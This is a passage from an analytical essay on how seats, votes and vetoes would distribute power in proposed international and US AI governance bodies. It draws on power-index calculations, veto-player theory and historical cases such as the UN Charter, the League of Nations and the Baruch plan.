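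Forethought explains the American majority mainly by feasibility. It thinks the most likely alternative is that the United States dominates AI without any partners, so an arrangement that gave the US much less would have little chance. The extra conditions for major decisions are meant to stop any one country from gaining control of superintelligence.

The proposal adds physical and technical safeguards to the founders' votes. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that no one could use the full set unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States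 from seizing the data centers once AGI exists. The note does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If it could, a country with 2% of the votes could stop the project.

Companies would be investors and contractors. They could buy some of the 23% on sale and would receive a share of the profits, but "companies do not get voting rights", and only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have board seats. Forethought would let companies invest because this would raise capital and win over the private sector. It would keep them off the board because governments would then find the project more acceptable and legitimate. One or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would still build the AI under contract, and their technical knowledge would probably give them considerable informal influence.

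Selling non-voting shares to companies could also change the balance among the states. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were excluded from the vote total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then pass major decisions alone under the appendix's rule, but not under the main text's rule, which also requires five other founders. A treaty would need to settle whether non-voting shares count toward the total and which rule applies before the smaller founders could know how much power they would have.

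Forethought modeled the project on Intelsat, an international satellite organization, and the treaty would be temporary, at least in principle. States would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of the arrival of AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. The draft includes no fallback if they fail to agree. If replacing the treaty counts as amending it, the United States could block any replacement that gave it less, and by then it might be far more powerful than when it signed.

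### Signatures on chip updates

Under both drafts, a state that lost a vote could still break the rules and face the consequences. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", consider a system that would make the rules technically difficult to break. Each AI chip would contain a security processor that can enforce rules on what the chip computes. For instance, it might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. Whoever controlled updates to the rules would then have a great deal of power over AI development everywhere.

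In the basic design, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs of states, controls updates to the chips' rules. The manufacturer programs the approvers' public keys into each chip during assembly. The chip accepts new rules only if all the approvers have signed them with the matching private keys, so any approver can veto a change. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months, so that nobody can keep running old rules indefinitely. If the approvers cannot agree on an update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current rules.

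The alternative is a vote in which an update needs *k* of *n* votes. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote too. No state would have a veto by right, but a state with enough votes could still block updates by itself. If an update needed 67 of 100 votes, blocking it would take 34. (Aarne and Petrie put the required number at *n* − *k*, here 33, which is one vote too few.) Two states could each hold 34 votes, but the remaining 32 would be too few for a third state to block updates alone. For three powers to each have a blocking share while everyone else kept at least half the votes, the threshold would have to be 85, with 16 votes for each power. Smaller states could then also block an update by combining 16 votes.

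Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on being an approver, or on having enough votes to act as one. Otherwise, the other states could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. They might do this over a political dispute, or to force a leading country to share its technology. No known mechanism could guarantee that the rules stay neutral.

Giving every approver a veto lets the one most tolerant of risk determine how strict the rules can be, and each additional approver slows agreement. A supermajority that can overrule a single state might also prevent that state from accumulating too much power. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept such a system if they were uncertain enough about who would be overruled. That seems unlikely for the United States and China, which can already see that they would be obvious targets. Smaller states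 might have more reason to accept it, although under the approver system they could also act as a bloc with one signature.

A veto over updates becomes much more dangerous if the chips stop working when the rules expire. Any approver could then demand concessions by refusing to sign. Worse, an approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could disable everyone else's by withholding its signature. Allowing approvers to extend the old rules reduces this danger but creates others. If one approver can grant an extension alone, it can publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its data centers. If a majority must agree, two of three approvers can refuse an extension to get concessions from the third.

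Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to reduce the problem. Approvers could keep their signing keys in devices that refuse to sign two conflicting updates. Chips whose rules had expired could fall back on a basic set that allowed ordinary uses of AI but not frontier research and development. A state that lost a vote would then have less to fear, though major states would probably still reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely. The fallback would be hard to build into early versions. Some people might welcome the power to halt everything, because they think AI development should continue only while all the main parties consent.

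Aarne and Petrie suggest a nearly opposite rule for licenses that allow particular chips to operate. A license from any one of several major states would be enough to keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. Each state could protect its own users' chips without being able to shut down anyone else's. This rule is a useful model for other powers that a leading state wants mainly for self-defense.

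States could also do without approvers by using the chips only to verify that others are following the rules, and responding to violations with diplomacy or sanctions. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable than built-in rules, because a country that caught another cheating could immediately abandon the rules too, leaving the cheater with a smaller lead. If they are right, states have less reason to choose built-in rules, the version of the system with the strongest veto in their report.

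### Bodies without special votes

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, including companies.

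The Assembly appoints the panel, with one vote for each state and no vetoes. In February 2026 it overwhelmingly approved the 40 members over strong objections from the United States (LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). A leading state can therefore be outvoted, but it loses little, because the panel only assesses evidence, the Dialogue only discusses policy, and neither can require a state or a company to do anything.

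China founded its own organization in July 2026. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. China was the first country to ratify, and by then the organization had 38 founding members, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua. The spokesman said the organization would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries and on building their capabilities.

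It is unclear how members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization will vote. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organization based on "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", but does not mention a voting rule. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, does not mention one either. It lists the main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. These descriptions are compatible with equal votes, consensus or a special role for China. China might not need a special vote, since it proposed the organization, hosts it and has far more advanced AI companies than the other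 founders named so far.

The UN bodies have no power to stop a training run, and the functions listed for the Chinese body don't include it. The researchers' drafts would all give someone that power. Leading states have not yet had to decide whether to accept equal votes in an AI body that could bind them, so the lack of special votes at the UN is not good evidence that they would.

### Seats for companies beside states

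The idea of bringing companies into international AI agreements goes back at least to *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), a Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was then running another AI developer, Inflection. They argued that governments neither understand nor control AI well enough to govern it alone, while technology companies exercise something like sovereign power in the digital spaces they run. In their view, an agreement that left out the companies would therefore fail, and involving them from the start would make rule-making more cooperative and reduce the need for costly, adversarial regulation later.

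Bremmer and Suleyman did not want companies to have the same rights as states, which act on behalf of their citizens. Companies would attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, but governments would reserve some subjects for themselves and have the final veto over policy. Bremmer and Suleyman also warned governments to guard against companies using their influence for private gain.

The essay's claim about control looks weaker now than in 2023. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic disable its newest models, without giving the company a seat on any governance body. The claim about understanding has held up better, since governments still depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier models. That dependence is a reason to give companies a way to supply information, such as an advisory seat, but it does not show that they need a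 vote alongside states.

The official bodies of 2026 follow little of the essay's advice. Companies can take part in the UN's Dialogue, but the Chinese-led organization is intergovernmental, and its announced members are all states. At its launch, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The researchers' drafts also limit companies' role. The American–Chinese treaty gives them no seats, and Forethought would let them invest but not vote. Only Aarne and Petrie consider that a company might get a vote on binding international rules, and they expect this to result from its bargaining power rather than a principle that companies should have one.

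## How much power does a seat or a veto give?

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. In the Council of Ministers of the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, even though Luxembourg had one vote to West Germany's four and West Germany had about 160 times as many people. A decision needed 12 votes and every other member had an even number of them, as the blog Numbers and Shapes explains in *Voting power*. The others therefore either reached 12 without Luxembourg or had at most 10, in which case one more vote was not enough.

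### The Shapley–Shubik index

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) introduced the best-known measure of voting power. Shapley and Shubik warned that people who revise a voting system can easily build in a bias without intending or noticing it. To calculate their index, suppose that members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time. The member who brings the total up to the required number of votes is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, so the members' shares add up to 100%.

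Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49, C has 1, and a decision needs 51. There are six possible orders. In the two orders that start with A, the second voter is pivotal, so B and C are pivotal once each. A is pivotal in the other four, because B and C have only 50 votes between them. A therefore has two-thirds of the power, while B and C have one-sixth each, although B has 49 times as many votes as C.

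The same method works for the UN Security Council, where a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no permanent member may block it. An elected member is pivotal only if it comes ninth and all five permanent members are among the eight ahead of it. The chance of coming ninth is 1/15. The eight ahead could be any of 3,003 groups drawn from the other fourteen members, and 84 of those groups contain all five permanent members. Multiplying 1/15 by 84/3,003 gives 0.19%. The ten elected members together have 1.9% of the power, which leaves about 19.6% for each permanent member. (This ignores abstentions, which permanent members can use to let a decision pass without supporting it.)

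Adding ordinary seats hardly reduces the power of members with a veto. The UN Security Council had eleven members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution until 1965, when it added four elected members. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* calculates that this enlargement reduced the permanent members' combined share of power only from 98.7% to 98.1%. Each elected member's share also fell, because more members split the remainder.

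An AI body that gave vetoes to companies would be somewhat less lopsided. In a nine-member body with three frontier developers, where a decision needs six votes, each member has one-ninth of the power if there are no vetoes. If each developer has a veto, any other member is pivotal only if it comes sixth and all three developers are among the five ahead of it. Of the 56 possible groups of five, 10 contain all three developers, so each non-developer has 1/9 × 10/56, or 2.0%, of the power, and each developer has 29.4%.

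| Members with a veto | Power of each veto holder | Power of each other member | Chance that a proposal passes if all vote at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.1% | 25.4% |
| One | 44.4% | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| Two | 36.1% | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| Three | 29.4% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| All nine | 11.1% | – | 0.2% |

A veto is worth most to a member when no other member has one, so a developer with a veto has reason to oppose vetoes for its rivals. Because the index divides up a fixed total, each member has 11.1% whether nobody has a veto or everybody does. But as the last column shows, a body in which everybody has a veto can do almost nothing.

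### Forethought's 52%

With 52% of the votes in Forethought's international project to build AGI, the United States would win every simple-majority vote, so its index for those decisions is 100% and every other member's is zero, like Luxembourg's. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any of them alone, because everyone else has only 48%, but it would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The eight other founders have 15 points between them, which is just enough, but losing even one founder of average size would leave the United States short. If many small holders shared the 48%, the American index for major decisions would be about 69%. The United States would be pivotal in every order except the roughly 31% in which the holders ahead of it have less than 14.7 points.

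These figures count all the equity, including companies' shares, which would carry no votes. The draft treaty doesn't specify the total from which to calculate two-thirds. Forethought's summary gives the United States "52% of votes", which fits a count of all the equity. That figure would also be correct if countries bought every share on sale.

If companies bought all 23 points on open sale and their shares were left out of the count, the American share would rise to 67.5%, just over the two-thirds it needs to pass a major decision alone. Even 22 points would be enough. The project would sell these shares in stages, and nobody could vote with unsold ones. If only shares with votes counted, the United States would therefore start with 67.5% and keep at least two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one percentage point. Some of the most important decisions, such as which company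 builds the AI, would probably come in that period.

It is also unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and many of these countries would not be members. If their shares carried no votes and were left out of the total, the United States would start with 52 of 67 votes, or 77.6%.

In all these cases, the United States would have a veto, because nobody could reach two-thirds without it. Only the founders' test, which requires six of the nine founders to agree and which the draft treaty omits, would restrain it. With that test, the vote would work like the one-veto case in the table, giving the United States 44.4% of the power and each of the other eight founders 6.9%. Any four of those eight could block a decision together. Without the test, their power index would be zero.

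### A veto over appointments

A similar calculation applies to FINRA, an industry-run regulator with 12 public and 10 industry governors. If the governors all vote independently, the industry governors together have 45% of the power. But if the industry governors always vote together, they need only two public governors to win. Counting the ten as one voter leaves thirteen voters to put in order, and the bloc is pivotal unless it comes first, second or last. Its index is therefore 10/13, or 77%. If the public governors also vote together, they win every time. A public majority therefore gives much less protection against an industry bloc when the public members often disagree with each other.

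Thomas's design for an AI regulator adds an indirect veto, because a new independent governor would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independents. On a board the size of FINRA's, a candidate would need six of the ten industry governors, so any five could block the appointment by withholding support. With one seat vacant, it would take six of the eleven sitting independents to block. Leaving aside the supervisor's veto, the industry governors have 59% of the power over the appointment, although they are only 10 of the 21 voters.

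Shapley and Shubik noted that when several groups must all approve a decision, a group's share of the power increases if fewer of its members are needed to block it. The industry governors have this advantage because there are ten of them, an even number, so half can block. With nine, blocking would take five, and the two groups would have equal power over the appointment. An odd number of industry seats would therefore be an easy improvement to Thomas's design, though a majority of the industry governors could still veto the appointment.

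### What the index leaves out

The index treats every order as equally likely, so it assumes nothing about what the members want. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis considered this a fatal flaw in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999). They argued that power indices either ignore preferences or include them in ways that give unstable and misleading results, and that no index can capture the order in which institutions act, especially who gets to make proposals. Defenders replied that indices are useful for designing institutions, because designers do not know which disputes will come up. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis objected that the defenders modeled this uncertainty by treating all outcomes as equally likely.

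For an AI body, both sides are partly right. Nobody can predict the disputes of 2040, so the index is a reasonable check on whether a charter gives some members far more power than its drafters intended. Calculating it shows, for instance, that the United States might start Forethought's project with complete control. But some preferences are easy to predict. Developers will often oppose costly rules together, and an index that treats their governors as independent then understates their power.

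Control of the agenda can matter as much as votes. In Thomas's design, the board would approve rules but not originate them. Technical staff would write the drafts, and member companies would lend employees to the drafting committees to keep the committees' expertise current. This is a sensible way to get competent rules, but it gives companies influence before the board votes, which is not reflected in the number of seats they hold. Developers also know more about their own models than the governors do, so they can affect which risks the board hears about. A member that pays a large part of the budget also has influence because it can threaten to stop paying.

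A member that could do well alone can also threaten to leave. Forethought notes that the United States could have built a communications satellite system by itself but wanted the public relations benefits of an international organization, Intelsat. Under Intelsat's interim agreements, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required at least some European support. After 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without European support. So the Europeans could delay a decision the United States wanted but not block it.

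According to Forethought, the executive board of the International Monetary Fund tries to reach consensus and rarely votes formally. Changes to the fund's articles and quotas need 85% of the votes, and only the United States has a large enough share to veto them by itself. Members may drop a proposal because they expect it to be vetoed, so a record of few vetoes is weak evidence that a veto has little effect.

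### Why more vetoes make change harder

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Each veto player accepts only outcomes that it prefers to the status quo, so a change is possible only if all of them accept it. Tsebelis calls the set of outcomes they would all accept the winset.

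Suppose developers must test each new model for 20 days before release, and every veto player must agree to any change. One developer with a veto wants 30 days of testing, and a government with a veto wants 50. If each prefers whatever is closest to its ideal, the developer accepts anything between 20 and 40 days and the government anything between 20 and 80, so they can agree on anything between 20 and 40.

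A third veto player that prefers 25 days accepts only 20 to 30, so the range shrinks to that. If another prefers 15 days, it rejects every increase, so the rule cannot change. Adding a veto player can shrink the range but never widen it.

Some vetoes make no difference. If the new veto player prefers 40 days, it accepts anything between 20 and 60, which includes everything the developer and the government could agree on. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The number of vetoes matters less than how far apart their holders' preferences are. In the nine-member body, three developers with vetoes and nearly identical interests would obstruct little more than one of them would, and far less than an American developer, a Chinese developer and a government that wanted to stop frontier training would if each had a veto.

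The example also shows the value of making the proposal. If the developer can make the government a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose 30 days, whereas the government would propose just under 40. Once the player that would like 25 days also has a veto, the proposal can only be between 25 and about 30 days, depending on who makes it. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) makes the more general point that control of the agenda matters less when few changes are possible.

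The European Union is an example of removing vetoes. Its members had long decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers, so every government had a veto. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced voting by qualified majority. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the members completed the single market within five years. The case fits the theory well, although the voting rule was probably not the only cause, since the governments also wanted a single market.

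Rules about absence can create vetoes that nobody intended. Tsebelis points out that if a measure needs the support of half of all members and a third of them are away, three-quarters of those present must vote for it. Recusal has the same effect. If the three developers in the nine-member body had to recuse themselves from a decision but it still needed six votes, the other six members would have to be unanimous, so each would have a veto. A rule meant to limit the developers' influence would then make the developers harder to regulate. Requiring support from two-thirds of the members who vote would avoid this.

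Tsebelis developed veto player theory for legislatures and set aside cases in which someone compensates a veto player for agreeing. States do compensate each other in this way, and a country might accept a rule it dislikes in return for chips or access to models. A veto in an AI body could therefore lead to a deal with large concessions where the theory predicts deadlock.

### The default outcome

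Tsebelis usually refers to the status quo, but explains in a footnote in the 2002 book that "default outcome" would be more accurate. The two are usually the same, because when a legislature fails to pass a new law, the old one stays in force. But the founders of a new body can choose a different default, and their choice may affect results more than the number of vetoes does.

If the members of the nine-member body vote at random and three developers have vetoes, a proposal passes 8.2% of the time. If training is legal unless the body restricts it, the vetoes make restrictions rare and so favor continued training. If training needs the body's permission, they make permits rare and so favor caution. Each developer's power index is 29.4% in both cases.

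Vetoes favor caution in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because large training runs stay forbidden until both the United States and China agree otherwise. Each country would have half the power on the Executive Council by the index, but neither could use its veto to start such a run. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) would have the government stop or discourage releases with a serious risk of catastrophe, so developers could release their models by default. If developers had a veto over the government's decision to block a release, they could keep a dangerous model on the market.

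Changing what happens by default can reverse the effect of a veto in the UN Security Council. Normally, the Council needs a new decision to impose sanctions, so a permanent member can protect a friendly country by blocking it. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, earlier UN sanctions would instead return 30 days after a party to the deal reported significant violations, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. According to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the drafters designed this "snapback" so that no permanent member could veto it.

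France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism in 2025. On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to continue the relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favor, while nine members voted against and two abstained, the United Nations reported in *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution fell short of the nine votes it needed, and even with nine, France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed it. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop the old sanctions from returning, although they could have vetoed new ones.

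The emergency rule in Scher and colleagues' draft has the opposite default. Tighter training limits lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, so either country can end an emergency restriction by withholding its approval. If the restriction instead stayed in force until both countries agreed to lift it, either could use its veto to keep it in place. That would give the head of the technical body a great deal of power, which may be why the draft lets the limits lapse.

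A default also has to take effect in practice. UN News (2025) reported that before the vote on Iran, Russia's ambassador rejected three European countries' claim to have triggered the snapback and called their sanctions illegal. A state that disputed an AI body's default could keep training on its own chips, unless the chips themselves enforced the rule.

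## Do guaranteed roles bring holdouts in?

A guaranteed role can bring in a holdout only if it makes membership worth at least as much to the holdout as staying out. Suppose a developer values staying out at 10 units and ordinary membership of an AI governance body at 8, because the rules would slow its work. The developer joins if a veto adds 3 units, which raises the value of membership to 11, but not if the veto adds only 1.

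The members offering the role gain from the holdout's presence, because the rules then cover its models too, but they lose the decisions that it blocks or weakens. They should offer the role only if the gain is larger than the loss. For example, if they gain 3 from the holdout's presence and lose 4 from its veto, they are better off without it, even if it is willing to join.

A guaranteed role brings in a holdout only if the holdout prefers staying out to ordinary membership but finds membership with the role at least as good as staying out. If it would have joined anyway, the other members have given it a veto without gaining anything. They may find it hard to tell whether it would have, because a holdout willing to accept ordinary membership still has good reason to deny it. So when a country with a guaranteed seat joins, that doesn't prove the seat brought it in.

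### Who can go ahead without whom

A veto inside a body is worth less if other members can act outside it. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modeled bargaining in the UN Security Council when a superpower can act alone or with its allies. One dissatisfied permanent member can preserve the status quo if nobody can act outside the Council. But if the superpower can, a veto only withholds the Council's approval, and the other permanent members may accept a compromise to keep some influence over what happens. In 1999, Russia and China could deny NATO the Council's authorization to bomb Yugoslavia but couldn't stop the bombing. Similarly, a Chinese veto in an AI body would be worth little if the United States could adopt the same rules with its allies and enforce them through chip exports.

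The outside option also depends on what everyone else does. Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that some states have "go-it-alone power", the ability to set up an arrangement without the others and so remove the status quo the others preferred. In Gruber's account, Mexico's leaders sought a North American trade agreement largely because the United States and Canada had already made one with each other, which left Mexico worse off outside than before. A country can therefore join a body voluntarily and still wish it had never been created.

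The United States and China together could probably bring most other countries into an AI agreement without offering them seats, as Scher and colleagues expect in their draft treaty. But no group of other countries could bring in the United States or China that way.

### The veto at San Francisco

The founding of the United Nations is the best evidence that a veto can bring in powerful states. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. When delegates from 50 countries met in San Francisco that spring to write the Charter, many smaller states, led by Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, objected to the rule and gave the sponsoring powers 23 questions about when the veto would apply. The sponsors replied that they could not be expected to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

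Australia then proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. The amendment failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, and the Yalta rule passed by 30 votes to 2, also with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, recalled in a memoir that he had told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy of the draft in front of them.

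The threat was probably genuine. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state until late 1944, later wrote that the United States would not have stayed in the organization for a day without its veto. The Soviet Union expected Western countries and their friends to outvote it regularly, so it had little to gain from joining without a veto. The smaller states were better off with a Charter that included the veto than with no Charter, because the great powers would have run the postwar settlement with or without them.

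But the great powers did not need everything they asked for. In early June the Soviet delegation insisted that a permanent member should be able to veto even the discussion of a dispute. The Americans refused, and Stalin gave way within days, after the American envoy Harry Hopkins raised the matter in Moscow. The smaller states might have won more if they had held out longer over peaceful settlement, but most were unwilling to risk the Charter to find out. The founders of an AI body would face the same uncertainty. They could reasonably start by offering a veto over a few specified matters, such as enforcement against the holder, and see whether the holdout leaves the negotiations.

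### The empty American seat at the League of Nations

A generation earlier, the founders of the League of Nations had offered the United States much the same role, and it stayed out. Article 4 of the League's Covenant gave the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan permanent seats on the Council. Article 5 required unanimity for most decisions, so the United States, like every other Council member, would have had a veto. In August 1919 President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee that the Council could not even advise members to act against an aggressor without the American vote, unless the United States was itself a party to the dispute.

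The senators objected mainly to Article 10, under which members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against aggression. Henry Cabot Lodge, the committee's chairman, proposed reservations, one of which stated that the United States had no such obligation unless Congress accepted it in the particular case. Wilson refused to compromise and asked Democrats to vote against the amended treaty. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favor, seven votes short of the two-thirds needed.

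A majority of the senators who voted were willing to join the League on some terms. The offer of a Council seat failed because of the obligations in the treaty, Wilson's stubbornness and the two-thirds rule. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government needs a deal that both foreign governments and its own legislature will accept. The participation condition therefore has to hold for everyone who can stop ratification. The Council seat would have given power to the president, who would have instructed the American representative, but nothing to a senator who wanted Congress to decide when the country went to war.

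The League won over one important holdout, Germany, with a permanent seat. Germany made the seat a condition of joining and got it in September 1926. But Brazil, which held a temporary seat, had also demanded a permanent one and had blocked Germany's admission that March. When it didn't get one, Brazil gave notice that it would leave. Germany announced its own withdrawal in 1933, under Hitler. The guaranteed seat brought Germany in for a while but helped to drive Brazil out, an effect that is easy to overlook when negotiating with a single holdout.

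### No veto on atomic punishment

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that deliberately excluded a veto. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect countries for secret work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Any country that broke the rules would face swift punishment, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

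The Soviet Union demanded that the Security Council, where it had a veto, keep control over punishment. It proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months, before any comparable system of control was in place. In December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's work, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

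The American position makes sense under the participation condition. If a violator could veto its own punishment, the other countries would give up their weapons for a promise that nobody could enforce through the treaty. Soviet membership on those terms might have been worth less to the United States than no agreement. Critics at the time, including Dean Acheson, who had led work on an earlier version of the plan, thought the argument over the veto was a distraction. If a great power started building bombs in secret, the others would have to respond outside the treaty whatever its voting rules were.

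A veto probably would not have changed the Soviet answer. The plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors and put the Soviet atomic industry under an authority with a Western majority, and the United States would have kept its bombs in the meantime. Late in 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that the veto should not apply to routine inspections. This narrowed the disagreement over voting, but the two sides came no closer to a deal. Stalin had also begun a crash program in 1945 to build a bomb. Holloway (1994) argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Stalin would have wanted one even if the Americans had been more open with the Soviet Union during the war.

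Of the historical cases, this is the closest to AI because it concerned control over a dangerous technology in which one country led. The Soviet Union had joined the United Nations with a veto only a year earlier, but the UN Charter did not require it to admit inspectors or stop a weapons program. A veto seems to do more to reassure a state about a body's future decisions than to make up for obligations that begin immediately.

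### A seabed seat for the largest economy

The United States objected to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea partly over voting power, and the other countries made large concessions in response. The convention, completed in 1982, created an International Seabed Authority to control mining beneath the high seas. President Reagan refused to sign it. His administration wanted more influence over the authority's decisions, and it objected to rules that limited production, required mining companies to share technology and allowed later amendments to bind the United States without its consent. Most other industrialized countries also held back.

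In 1994 negotiators rewrote the mining rules. The new agreement guarantees a seat on the authority's 36-member Council to the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect that November, which was the United States. The seat is in a group of four large consumers of minerals. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a substantive decision, the decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any of several groups can block it. The United States would therefore need two of the other three large consumers to block a decision with it. It would also sit on the finance committee, which reserves places for the five largest contributors until the authority can fund itself. The committee decides by consensus, so each of the five has something close to a veto over the budget.

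The agreement also dropped the production limits and compulsory technology transfer. Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom joined within a few years. None of them had a guaranteed seat like the one offered to the United States, so they probably joined because of the better mining rules, although voting by groups also protected them.

The United States signed the agreement but has never ratified it. The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate did not vote. By July 2012, 34 senators had declared their opposition, exactly enough to defeat a treaty. They objected to giving power to an international organization and to paying it a share of the revenue from oil and gas far offshore, and a Council seat resolved neither complaint. The United States also gave up little by staying out, because it treats most of the convention's navigation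 rules as customary law and claims those rights without being a member. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under an American law from 1980, bypassing the authority.

The other countries also made their concessions, including the American seat, in 1994, before they knew whether the United States would ratify. The improved terms have stayed in place since. The founders of an AI body could avoid this by having a special role take effect only once its holder ratifies the agreement, and by withdrawing the offer after a set date.

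### Meta, Nvidia and the stalled order

Guaranteed roles have worked best at bringing in states that wanted the body to exist but feared that others would outvote them, and have done little to bring in states that objected to the obligations themselves. The opposition to a new American AI regulator in 2026 looks more like an objection to the obligations, though the reports conflict.

White House officials presented a plan for an industry-run regulator to President Trump, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Trump called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in the week of 17 August. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person familiar with the call said Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to change course and had argued only that the regulator's appointees should share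 Trump's approach to AI. Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reports the concern that even a month could put the American lead over China at risk.

If the official is right, Zuckerberg objected to the delay that a regulator would cause, and one vote on its board would not have prevented that. If the other account is right, Meta was bargaining over who would run the regulator, and the right appointments might have satisfied it. Either way, Meta already had the prospect of a role. Industry would have run the body modeled on FINRA, and it would also have run the alternative that Constantin reported officials were considering, a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

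People familiar with the matter, cited by 李, said the draft executive order stalled because Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) adds Elon Musk to the executives who called the White House. Musk's position is unclear, since he had praised the proposal for a standards body in July and supported a call for slower AI development in September. The order also faced other obstacles, as Trump dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes and neither Congress nor the White House was pushing hard for new rules before the November elections. The executives' opposition probably mattered, but these reports don't establish whether the order would have gone ahead without it.

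Huang had little to gain from a reserved seat. Nvidia sells chips to developers, so it might not have qualified for a board seat reserved for companies with frontier models. If the reports are broadly right, both executives could already influence the president directly, and a formal role adds little for a company that can help stop a regulator from being created.

Meta has joined when the terms suited it. In June, the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for a voluntary government review that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined, according to Hale (2026) in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. In September, Zuckerberg drafted a voluntary accord for the White House. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026) reports that the accord came out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner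 and that Huang helped gather support. It asks developers for four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timeline. Meta signed it alongside Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Writing the terms gave Meta more influence than a vote on them would have, and those terms left it free to decide how much to change.

### Holdouts or outsiders?

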